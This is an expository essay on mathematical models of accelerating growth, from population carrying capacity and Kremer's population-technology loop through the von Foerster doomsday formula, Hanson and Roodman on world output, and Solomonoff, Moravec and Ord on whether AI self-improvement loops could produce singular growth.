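The maximum rate k may not be fixed either. *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity* (2012) holds it fixed on the grounds that birth and death rates hardly change over the period of observation, while the ceiling K responds to what the population does within that period. This is plausible for animals but much less so for a technology whose improvements also speed up its own production, because then k rises together with K.

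Yukalov and colleagues do obtain singular growth in a separate regime, in which cooperation between members outweighs competition. They reverse the sign of the braking term, so that in scaled units

dA/dt = A + A²/K

*Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023) derives the same kind of singularity by adding a cooperation term to an ordinary constant growth rate, so the presence of others makes each member grow faster. In this equation, K divides the benefit of cooperation instead of acting as a ceiling, so a higher K weakens that benefit. If the delay is long, K stays at its starting value for the whole period, and the growth rate rises linearly with the population until the population becomes infinite. If b is positive and the delay is short enough, K rises along with the population and weakens the benefit of cooperation, so growth is only exponential.

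### Animals that build their own habitat

Beavers build dams, which create ponds where more beavers can live. Ecologists call organisms that change their surroundings in this way ecosystem engineers. William Gurney and John Lawton published a population model of them in 1996. Kim Cuddington, Will Wilson and Alan Hastings examined the feedback between such organisms and their environment more generally in 2009.

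Cohen's equations leave out the maintenance that dams need. In his model with c above zero, room that the population has created never disappears. Suppose instead that each beaver adds room for m more beavers per year, and that a fraction d of all the created room is lost each year as dams break and ponds silt up. The created room stops changing when losses equal additions, at m/d places per living beaver. This ratio is the b of the delayed model.

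If each beaver adds room for 0.2 beavers a year and 40% of that added room is lost every year, then b is 0.5 and the population settles at twice the natural ceiling. If only 10% is lost, b is 2 and the population runs away. The only difference is how long the dams last. The same would hold for irrigation canals or any other human work that raises a ceiling and then decays. Runaway growth here is still exponential, as long as more ponds don't make each beaver breed faster.

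Growth in Gurney and Lawton's model is limited because land is finite. The animals turn untouched land into habitat, the habitat wears out, and the worn-out land has to recover before they can use it again. The population can raise its ceiling only by using up untouched land, so b can stay above 1 only while some is left. If the worn-out land recovers slowly, the population may face a lower ceiling after the expansion than at its peak.

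### Which of these models fit real populations?

Yukalov and colleagues classify the possible solutions of their equation but don't fit any of them to data. The main difficulty with the other models is that nobody has measured a ceiling directly. Researchers usually infer it from the population curve it is supposed to explain.

Meyer and Ausubel's fits for England and Japan use a model with one freely placed change of ceiling, which will probably fit any population that sped up once, whatever the cause. The fits show that a single logistic is too simple for these countries, but not that a limit held back the population before the change. A forecaster also can't use them to predict when the next change will come or how large it will be.

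Stutz gave Cohen's variant a stricter test. He ran it year by year from 1 CE for six combinations of starting population and growth constant, and compared the results with historical estimates and censuses from 1750 to 2012. With Cohen's illustrative L of 3.7 billion, the model roughly reproduces history and predicts that growth will level off in this century. But other values reduced the average error by a factor of three or four, and the best of them put L in the tens of billions. With those values, the model misses the slowdown that censuses had already recorded for two decades. One of the best fits reaches 59 billion people in 2100 and levels off at 286 billion by 2500.

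The world's growth rate did rise with population and then fall, as the model requires, but it fell much earlier than the parameters that best fit the acceleration imply. The cause may lie outside the model. DASIL points out that a slowdown is more likely to come from rising incomes, which lead people to have fewer children, than from a shortage of room.

Stutz's own remedy was to let consumption lower the ceiling by an amount that rises faster than the population. The extended model fits history about as well as Cohen's and also agrees with the United Nations' projections for this century. But it has two additional parameters, which Stutz tuned to bring the curve closer to those projections, which are themselves forecasts. The agreement therefore shows only that the model can be adjusted to level off about when the projections do. If the model is right, the coming plateau will be fragile,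 because each additional person near the final level lowers the ceiling. Stutz warns that a small initial decline could turn into a long one.

The evidence that people have raised their ceiling is much stronger than the evidence for any particular equation. Lehman and colleagues recall in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* that Pearl and others predicted a series of carrying capacities for humanity, and that the world's population passed each one without a pause. This history doesn't show whether each additional person raised the carrying capacity by more than one person or by slightly less. In Cohen's model, the first leads to singular growth and the second to a plateau.

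A measure of the ceiling that doesn't come from the population curve would help. Hopfenberg (2003) tried food supply, using food data as a moving ceiling in the logistic equation, and the resulting population estimates agreed with the actual numbers. However, farmers grow what people will buy, so food supply would follow population closely even if food had never been the limit.

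## When growth raises its own rate: the record of population and output

A model can also leave the ceiling out and let the growth rate depend directly on size:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

The growth rate is then kAᵖ⁻¹, so each doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2ᵖ⁻¹. Growth is exponential when the growth exponent p is 1 and follows a hyperbola when p is 2. When p is 1.5, the growth rate rises by 41% with every doubling of A.

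### From the exponent to a date

Collecting the A terms on one side and integrating gives, for any p other than 1,

A¹⁻ᵖ = A₀¹⁻ᵖ − (p − 1)kt

where A₀ is the size at the start. If p is above 1, the left-hand side gets smaller as A gets larger. It loses the same amount every year, and when it reaches zero, A is infinite. Since kA₀ᵖ⁻¹ is the growth rate at the start, this happens after

years until infinity = 1 / ((p − 1) × growth rate at the start)

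Any point on the curve can serve as the start. With p at 2 and a growth rate of 10% a year, the formula gives ten years, the same as for the earlier hyperbola. The table shows how something that starts at size 1 and at first grows by 10% a year would grow under other exponents.

| Growth exponent p | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Size at year 50 | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | 12 | grows without limit, but ever more slowly |
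| 1 | × 1 | 148 | exponential, 10% a year |
| 1.1 | × 1.07 | 1,024 | infinite at year 100 |
| 1.55 | × 1.46 | none | infinite at year 18 |
| 2 | × 2 | none | infinite at year 10 |

When the exponent p is close to 1, the date at which the curve reaches infinity is very sensitive to p. Lowering p from 1.1 to 1.05 moves that date from year 100 to year 200, although few data sets would let us distinguish the two exponents.

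### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined two older ideas to explain why the exponent might be above 1 for humanity. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until output per head has fallen back to the level at which births only just replace deaths. The second is that a larger population contains more potential inventors. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so each inventor's work can benefit everyone.

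Neither feedback is strong by itself. With land fixed, a population N with technology level T produces output T·N^(2/3), so doubling the population raises output by only 59%. Output per head is T/N^(1/3). If the population grows until output per head falls back to subsistence, N ends up proportional to T³. A single doubling of technology therefore lets the population grow eightfold, and then growth stops. If the population is instead fixed and each person adds the same small amount to T every year, technology rises linearly and its growth rate falls.

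With both feedbacks, doubling T makes the population eight times as large. Eight times as many people add to T eight times as fast, but T is only twice as large, so its growth rate quadruples. The population always grows at three times the rate of technology, so its growth rate quadruples too. Since the population's growth rate quadruples when its size increases eightfold, the rate rises as N^(2/3), which makes p equal to 5/3. Because p is greater than 1, the combined process reaches infinity at a finite date, even though one of the two processes would stop on its own and the other would slow down.

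In Kremer's main version, each person raises technology by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, so technology would grow exponentially if the population were constant. When population grows along with technology, the combined exponent p is 2. He also lets inventions become harder to make as technology advances, and p stays above 1 unless they become much harder.

### Kremer's tests

Kremer's series of world population begins with 125,000 people a million years ago. He divided it into 37 periods and compared the growth rate in each with the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, whereas there would have been no relationship if technology had improved at a pace that did not depend on population. The fitted line gave almost no growth at a population of zero, as a hyperbola requires. When he estimated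 the exponent p instead of assuming it, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4. He advised caution about these estimates because neighbouring values fit the data almost equally well.

A correlation over time does not show that more people caused faster invention. Comparing modern countries doesn't help either, because they share inventions. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but uses inventions from all over the world. Kremer therefore looked for regions that could not exchange ideas. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If these regions had about the same population density at the time, the larger ones had more inventors from the start and should have had better technology and denser populations by 1500.

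The ranking came out as predicted. The Old World was technologically ahead of the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea had cut them off.

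Kremer also calculated population densities. He gave every region the same density in 10,000 BC, 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose the productivity of inventors so that the calculated density for the Old World matched the actual one.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
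| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts almost no change in Australia and Tasmania, but it gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual population density. It also requires inventors to be about six times as productive as the population series implies. At that productivity, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite by about 1573. In Kremer's figures, the world's population was actually growing by about 0.25% a year.

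The comparison therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than it supports the equation. Even the evidence for the direction comes from four regions that differed in more than size. The Old World, for instance, had most of the large animals that people could domesticate.

Separate evidence supports the Malthusian half of the loop, in which extra output leads to a larger population. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation, using differences in land and in how early people took up farming. Better technology and better land went with denser populations but not with noticeably higher incomes.

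### The doomsday formula

Hyperbolic population growth was well known among population researchers long before Kremer gave it an economic explanation. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that animals in a growing population mostly get in one another's way, whereas people can communicate and form coalitions. Humanity, they argued, eventually becomes a single coalition in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play it better. The growth rate would then rise with the population.

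To test this, they collected estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They dropped those that seemed to copy one another, which left 24, and fitted a curve by least squares:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The power of 0.99 corresponds to a growth exponent p of 2.01, so the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. It typically deviated from the estimates by about 7%. The population becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, in mid-November, and the article's title gives the day as Friday, 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was presumably a joke, as Kremer also assumes.

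Von Foerster and colleagues calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same formula and the data of their own day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They also extended the curve backwards. It gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

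Von Foerster and his co-authors expected people to be "squeezed to death" rather than to starve. Technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, and they saw no reason why it should fail for the next three. To prevent the crowding, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", some means of holding the average family to just above two children. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as the latest to "cry extinction of the human race".

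The table compares the formula with the United Nations' estimates (rounded, in billions).

| Year | Formula of 1960 | United Nations | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

In 2026, the supposed year of doomsday, the world has a little over 8 billion people. But for three decades after 1960, the formula's figures were too low. According to *Human Population 2018* (2018), a set of lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the world reached 4 billion people in 1974, whereas the formula gives 1980. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. The world reached 7 billion in 2011, eleven years later than the formula predicted.

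Population growth fell below the hyperbola's path after the 1970s, about twenty years before the total fell below the curve, as expected from Yule's test. In Kremer's figures, growth peaked at 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula gave about 1.6%. The two were equal at 1.9% in the 1970s. In the 1980s, actual growth fell to 1.8%, while the formula gave 2.4%.

### Why the loop broke

Kremer explains the break without assuming a shortage of food or space. Biology limits how fast people can multiply, but not how fast technology can improve. Once inventions come quickly enough, output grows faster than population, and income per head rises. At low incomes, more income means that more children survive. At higher incomes, parents have fewer children because their working time, especially women's, is worth more and because spending more on each child's education becomes worthwhile. Population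 growth therefore first rises with income and then falls, which demographers call the demographic transition.

Von Foerster and colleagues had thought that reducing family size would require something like legislation or heavy taxes on parents of more than two children. In most countries, families became smaller without either. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports, from United Nations data, that women worldwide had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s.

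On this account, the acceleration ended because it made people richer, and richer people stopped having more children as output rose. Output kept growing, but it no longer raised the number of inventors in the same proportion.

The same equation for invention can produce both regimes. In one of Kremer's examples, the yearly addition to technology is proportional to N^(6/5) · T^(2/5). If the population follows technology as Malthus described, this gives a hyperbola with p equal to 2. If the population instead grows by 1% a year independently of technology, technology settles at steady growth of 2% a year. Kremer chose the two exponents to produce both results, so the example is not evidence for the equation. But it shows that a change in how people respond to income is enough to turn singular growth into exponential growth, even if invention works as before.

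### Separate eras of growth

After the demographic transition, population is a poor measure of what humanity can produce, and later studies have used world output instead. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used this measure to describe history as a few long eras, each with its own constant growth rate.

An economy's growth rate can rise even though each sector grows at a constant rate. Suppose a farming sector of size 100 doubles every 900 years, and an industrial sector of size 1 doubles every 15 years. Total output at first grows by about 0.1% a year. After a century the two sectors are nearly equal in size, and growth is 2.3%. After two centuries growth reaches 4.6% and stays there, because industry now makes up almost the whole economy. Someone with data from only the first 150 years could easily mistake the curve for a hyperbola.

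Hanson fitted two versions to estimates going back two million years. One adds the eras together, as in the example. The other, which he prefers, allows neighbouring eras to reinforce or displace each other.

| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
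| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions missed the data by less than 2% on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and became infinite in 2004. A closer fit was to be expected, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three. The simple sum also needs an era that Hanson found hard to interpret and that seems to be there mainly to smooth the rise of industry.

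Data from after 2000 don't favour Hanson's preferred version. In it, industry takes over only around 2020, and output should have been speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. According to Roodman, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, which is longer than the 15 years Hanson gave as the current doubling time.

Hanson suggests that a new era may have to wait until the economy is large or dense enough to support it, or that the chance of discovering one may rise with the size of the economy. He treats the past transitions as a sample of future ones. In the preferred version, each new era grows more than a hundred times as fast as the last, so the next would double output every one to two and a half weeks. (The final version of the paper, Hanson (2000), gives a doubling time of days.) He derives the dates 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162 from the simple sum. I put little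 weight on the precise speed because the sample contains only two changes between human eras and one comparison of the growth of animal brains with that of hunting societies.

### One long acceleration with random shocks

Roodman, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to a single equation but added chance. In his model, the growth rate of world output has a part that rises with output, a constant part for wear and tear, and a random shock at every moment. The shocks allow for history to have gone differently, as it might have if an epidemic had delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The model gives a range of possible values for each date, so one can check where in that range the actual values fall.

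Using output from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated that p is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most historical values fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's prediction from the previous value. When the model is run forward from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a challenge to the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

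By the formula for the blow-up date, leaving out shocks and wear and tear, a curve with p at 1.55 that becomes infinite 28 years after 2019 must already be growing by 6.5% a year in 2019. World output grew by only about 3.6% a year between 2000 and 2019. Starting from that rate, the same exponent puts the blow-up about fifty years away instead of 28. The model also doesn't fit the United States, a leading economy where income per head has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year, because the growth rate of a hyperbola keeps rising.

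Roodman replies that the steadiness is harder to explain. In standard growth theory, growth is steady only if some input, such as population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, growth almost always either dies out or explodes. He illustrates this with two simulated economies that have the same equations and nearly the same starting point. The one that begins with technology and capital at 0.03117 explodes around 1800, while the one that begins at 0.03107 never escapes poverty.

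This is a good argument against assuming that steady growth must continue, but a weaker one for the hyperbola, because Kremer's account gives a reason why one of the links has broken. In his companion piece for Open Philanthropy, Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, but during them people were not choosing to have fewer children as they grew richer. He also finds that if the model includes natural resources that the economy uses up, an explosion can turn into a collapse. He therefore concludes that the world economy tends towards instability, with a wide range of possible futures.

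### How good are the ancient figures?

All these readings depend on estimates of population and output for times when nobody measured either. Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the figures for most of history are too close to guesswork to show a steady acceleration. Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that could have been a one-off transition with its own causes.

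Two of the data sets in Kremer's appendix and tables support his point. For 4000 BC, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones give 7 million people, and the ecologist Edward Deevey gives 86.5 million. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, population growth was about nine times as fast in the four thousand years after that date as in the six thousand before. In Deevey's, it was less than a sixth as fast. The two sets therefore show opposite trends in growth over several thousand years of early farming.

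The output figures are not an independent check. DeLong (1998), in *Estimating World GDP*, took his population numbers from Kremer, who had most of them from McEvedy and Jones. For years before 1820, one of DeLong's methods estimates income per head from population growth. Hanson used DeLong's series with new figures for the period before 10,000 BC. The economist Angus Maddison produced the other standard series. He too drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human* (2023). Any systematic error in McEvedy and Jones's atlas would therefore appear in several studies that seem to confirm one another.

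Kremer had argued that random errors in the data would hide a hyperbola rather than create one. If the estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year will look too fast, so small populations will appear to grow quickly. He also found the positive relationship between population and growth rate in three other data sets, including Deevey's. But the very high growth rates of the twentieth century weigh heavily in such a regression, and they can produce a rising line whatever the growth rate was in 4000 BC.

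Even McEvedy and Jones's figures contain a long exception. The population grew by 0.12% a year in the thousand years before Christ and by 0.04% in the thousand years after, although it was much larger by then. When Kremer put more weight on long periods, in which such fluctuations average out, he found a significant relationship from 4000 BC onwards. He also tested for a break around 1800 and found none in the full series, but he could find one if he ended the series at 1960.

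The remaining conclusion is well established but modest. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been by far the fastest yet, and that either continuous acceleration or a new era could explain this.

### Is the loop circular?

In *Interpretations of Hyperbolic Growth*, Nielsen (2016) takes the opposite position to Garfinkel's, accepting the hyperbola but rejecting the mechanism. He argues that explaining population by technology and technology by population is circular. In his view, people multiply because of their sex drive, not because of technology, and can raise families with very little, as fast population growth in poor countries shows. He also doubts that the population could have stayed close to its ceiling for thousands of years, since the planet had plenty of room for so few people.

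Calling Kremer's explanation circular confuses a causal loop with a circular argument. A chicken farm grows because chickens lay eggs and eggs become chickens, which is a valid explanation. Kremer has separate reasons for each half of his loop, and he doesn't assume hyperbolic growth in either. Procreation alone doesn't explain hyperbolic growth, because constant birth and death rates give a constant growth rate, so something must have changed those rates as the population grew.

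Nielsen's doubt about the ceiling is more serious. Kremer's simple version does assume that the population always adjusts to the available technology. Ashraf and Galor's results make this plausible as an average over long periods, but they don't show that the population followed technology closely enough to produce a smooth curve.

### Machines in place of people

Population growth slowed because parents chose to have fewer children. The supply of machines that could do research would not depend on that choice. An economy could spend its output on more of these machines, and their inventions could raise output. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as AI turning money into researchers. The slowdown of the 1960s "cancelled" the singularity, as his subtitle puts it, and AI might bring it back.

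Kremer's equations apply to machine researchers with few changes. The cost of running a machine replaces subsistence, and the exponent would again be 5/3 or 2. If a growth rate of 3.6% a year lay on such a curve, the curve would reach infinity in 42 or 28 years, respectively. The actual pace would depend on the cost of a machine researcher, since a lower cost would raise the constant k. Factories can add machines faster than families can raise children, so the biological limit on growth would also disappear. Sandberg expects extremely rapid growth if minds can be copied, and Roodman names AI as the most plausible cause of a new acceleration.

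Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reports that models built for the present economy also typically predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers well enough. FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on a knife-edge, because growth fades out if doubling the machines slightly less than doubles output and becomes singular if it slightly more than doubles output. This is a strong objection to models in which machines only produce more machines, but a weaker one when the machines also improve technology. In Kremer's loop, doubling the population raised output by only 59%, and new technology still pushed the exponent above 1. The objection then depends on how much harder each invention is than the last.

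On Hanson's reading, the growth rate would jump instead of following a curve. Within a fairly short time it would reach a much higher level, with output doubling in weeks, and it would stay there until another era began. During the jump, the two accounts would be hard to tell apart. Roodman points out that an endless series of such jumps would also end in a singularity.

Nielsen's account gives little reason to expect either outcome from numbers alone. He holds that technology depends on creative ideas rather than on the number of people, so a million machines would matter only if they had ideas of their own. If Garfinkel is right, we can learn almost nothing from the ancient record about how growth would respond to machine researchers. AI could still set off a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution, but the case for that would have to rest on evidence about AI itself.

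## The time each loop takes

In the equations for population and output, every increase speeds up further growth at once. But a machine researcher's design for a better machine does nothing for research until someone builds it. Whether growth can be singular depends on how short this delay can become.

### Solomonoff's halving times

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff started from the price of computing power, which was halving about every four years. He assumed that the pace of this improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones, the price halves every two years, and cheaper computing then makes still more artificial scientists affordable.

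In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers a case in which AI does all the work of making computers faster and itself runs on those computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI then thinks twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. If each doubling continues to take half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into four years.

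Solomonoff's own model has more researchers instead of faster ones. Let c be the size of the computer science community, with the human community as 1, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

dc/dt = Rx

growth rate of x = 0.173c

The constant R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists, and 0.173 is the growth rate that doubles x every four years when c is 1. The two equations make the yearly increase in c rise with c², as in hyperbolic growth. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculated that c then becomes infinite after 4.6 years. This takes 11 years with a tenth of the money and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the falling price offsets most of the cut.

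Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to 10,000 human brains would cost 100 million dollars by about 2025. With spending of 10 million dollars a year from then on, his equations reached infinity in 11 years. He took this to mean that the equations would fail near that date, but he thought at least hundredfold growth was very likely by then. He considered the critical assumption to be that computing would keep getting cheaper at such a pace. Sustaining that pace had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

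### How much acceleration is enough

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how far he could weaken such a model before growth no longer became infinite at a finite date. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, as a better sorting method and a better chip layout multiply each other's effect. He considered this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. Growth became exponential when he made computing power proportional to knowledge, but it again became infinite at a finite date when he made computing power rise with the square of knowledge. The square is plausible because knowledge might raise both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

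The same threshold appears if one counts generations of machines, each of which designs the next. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor and the nth works n times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. A thousand generations take 15 years and a million take 29, but the total grows without limit, so an infinite number of generations would take infinitely long. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast, the second takes 6 months, the third takes less than 3, and the whole infinite series takes 3.3 years.

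Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found growth that is faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite:

dA/dt = kA(1 + ln A)

The growth rate is k(1 + ln A). Under a power law with p above 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate. Here each doubling only adds to it, by 0.69k. As a result, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which makes the growth of A doubly exponential. (Ord writes the equation as dA/dt = A log A, which has the same effect. The added 1 lets the curve start at size 1.)

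The table compares this equation with others that start at size 1 and at first grow by 10% a year.

| Growth rate at size A | Size at year 5 | Size at year 9 | Size at year 20 | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.4 | exponential |
| k(1 + ln A) | 1.91 | 4.3 | 595 | growth rate doubles every 7 years, never infinite |
| kA | 2 | 10 | none | infinite at year 10 |
| k(1 + ln A)² | 2.72 | 8,100 | none | infinite at year 10 |

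Squaring the logarithmic factor is enough to bring the infinite date back, although the logarithm rises much more slowly than A. To see why, write the growth equation in its general form, dA/dt = f(A). Growing by a small amount dA takes the time dA/f(A), and adding up these times all the way gives

time until infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting size A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite and f(A) stays above zero, so that growth never stops. Ord calls the finite-integral requirement the blow-up condition. One can also check it by adding up the doubling times. If the growth rate is k(1 + ln A), later doubling times shrink roughly as 1/n, like those of the generations that are n times as fast, and their total has no limit. If 1 + ln A is squared, they shrink roughly as 1/n², and the total is finite.

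In Ord's example, the logarithm could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits a little from the others' work, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A. Kurzweil preferred this equation to those with a higher power because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, though few people take a singular equation that literally. But in a continuous model, this kind of growth needs a fairly exact balance. If researchers duplicate one another's work, or if ideas get even slightly harder to find, growth can easily drop below exponential.

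### A loop of fixed length

If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the amplified sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to it, so the volume rises in steps. The steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the result well. In AI, they could last months or years. Ord therefore counts trips round the loop. If Aₙ is the capability after n loops, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

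If f(A) = A², capability starts at 1 and every loop lasts a year, then capability at the end of each of the first five years is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous equation with the same f reaches infinity after one year. The stepwise version grows doubly exponentially. It stays finite at every date, whatever f is, because only finitely many loops fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

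Even if developers start new loops before earlier ones finish, capability stays finite at all times as long as every improvement needs a fixed time T before it contributes to further improvements. Progress during the next T then depends only on capabilities that already exist. These are finite, so capability at the end of the period is finite too, and the same argument applies to each period after that.

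The generation time therefore differs from the doubling time. In the example with A², the generation time stays at one year, but the doubling time shrinks towards zero because each yearly loop contains more doublings than the last. Doubling times that shrink towards zero indicate super-exponential growth, but not necessarily singular growth.

### Ord's theorem

Singular growth becomes possible again if the loops themselves get shorter. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth loop and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when both of these conditions hold:

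T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows beyond every limit

Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher known for dividing a finite journey into infinitely many stages. Both conditions are necessary, since infinitely many loops achieve little if their improvements add up to a fixed total, and limitless improvements take forever if the loops are too slow. The improvements don't have to grow from one loop to the next, since adding 1 in each loop is enough if the loops shorten quickly enough.

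Two of Ord's examples show how sharply the theorem separates the cases. In one process, the nth loop takes 1/n of the time of the first and multiplies A by 2^A, but the process is not singular because the loop times have no finite total. The other process is singular even though its nth loop adds only 1/n to A, since that loop takes 1/n^1.01 of the time of the first.

Numerical examples show how little the distinction between singular and non-singular growth can matter in practice. Let both processes start at 1, with a first loop of one year. The non-singular process reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048. After the fourth loop, little more than two years from the start, it reaches a number with 620 digits. The singular process is at about 70 after 50 years, when each loop would have to be about as short as the time light takes to cross an atomic nucleus. It becomes infinite in the hundredth year,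 but one year before that it has reached only about 460.

The theorem thus rules out growth that reaches infinity at a finite date when loops have a minimum length, but it does not limit how high the curve can otherwise climb. In the continuous power law, all super-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date, whereas super-exponential growth that never does so becomes the normal case when each loop takes time. Ord considers this the more realistic picture of AI.

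### How long the loops in AI take

The possible loops take anywhere from seconds to decades. Developing a successor to EUV lithography, the technique that prints the finest structures on today's chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. A model can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds.

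The shortest loop improves only a small part of what makes an AI system better, so its speed alone does not determine how fast the whole system improves. As Ord expects, a fixed model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably find some improvements and then run out. Going much further would require a better model. Post-training, which adapts a model after pretraining, lies between rewriting the scaffold and pretraining a new model. Its loop can skip the months of pretraining because it starts from an existing model, but it too may run out of improvements if the underlying model stays the same.

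Training could become faster as the technology improves. According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), a self-described rough research note, training a leading model took about three months, while one to two years passed between such models. Its central estimate is that the efficiency of AI software must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, developers must also halve the training time. One more doubling of efficiency lets them do this by training an equally good model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same computation. Each doubling of the pace therefore requires six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

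Retraining causes a longer delay if AI takes over the research suddenly, before training runs have become shorter. In one of Forethought's spreadsheet models, software becomes infinitely efficient after 5 months if no retraining is necessary. This takes 10 months if training runs initially last 30 days, and 16 months if they initially last 100 days.

The spreadsheet reaches infinity only because it treats retraining as continuous and sets no minimum duration for it. A minimum would prevent that, but it might take effect very late. If every six doublings of efficiency halve the cycle, as in the central estimate, efficiency will have risen a millionfold by the time a training run shrinks from 100 days to 10, and a trillionfold by the time it shrinks to one day. Software might well reach some other limit first. Forethought also considers a case in which two doublings halve the cycle, retraining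 included. Training runs would then shrink to 10 days after only a hundredfold gain, so a 10-day minimum would interrupt the acceleration early. The minimum matters most in the scenarios with the fastest acceleration. It would also matter more if developers could not spread training over enough chips at once, because better software would then shorten the runs by less.

### From acceleration to a plateau

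Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they settle at some shortest value, capability then grows linearly if every loop adds the same amount, or exponentially if every loop improves it by the same percentage. The exponential rate would be higher than before AI began to shorten the loops. Ord finds exponential growth quite plausible here and describes four phases that an intelligence explosion might then pass through.

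In this illustration, each loop improves capability by 20% and takes a year while people do all the research. From year 0, AI makes each loop 10% shorter than the last, down to a minimum of one month. Capability starts at 1 and has a ceiling of one million.

| Phase | Years in the example | What happens | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | before year 0 | people do the research, and capability doubles every 3.8 years | exponential |
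| 1 | 0 to 9 | loops get shorter, and the doubling time falls to 3.8 months | super-exponential for a time |
| 2 | 9 to 12.5 | loops have reached their shortest length, and capability grows almost ninefold a year | exponential |
| 3 | from 12.5 | capability nears its ceiling, passes half of it in year 13 or 14 and 99% about two years later | levels off, as a logistic curve |

If there were no minimum loop time, the loop times would add up to exactly ten years and growth would be singular, with capability reaching infinity in year 10, even though no loop raises capability by more than 20%. With a minimum loop time, the curve is identical to the singular one until shortly after year 9. Capability is about 410 in year 10 and then rises more than two-thousandfold.

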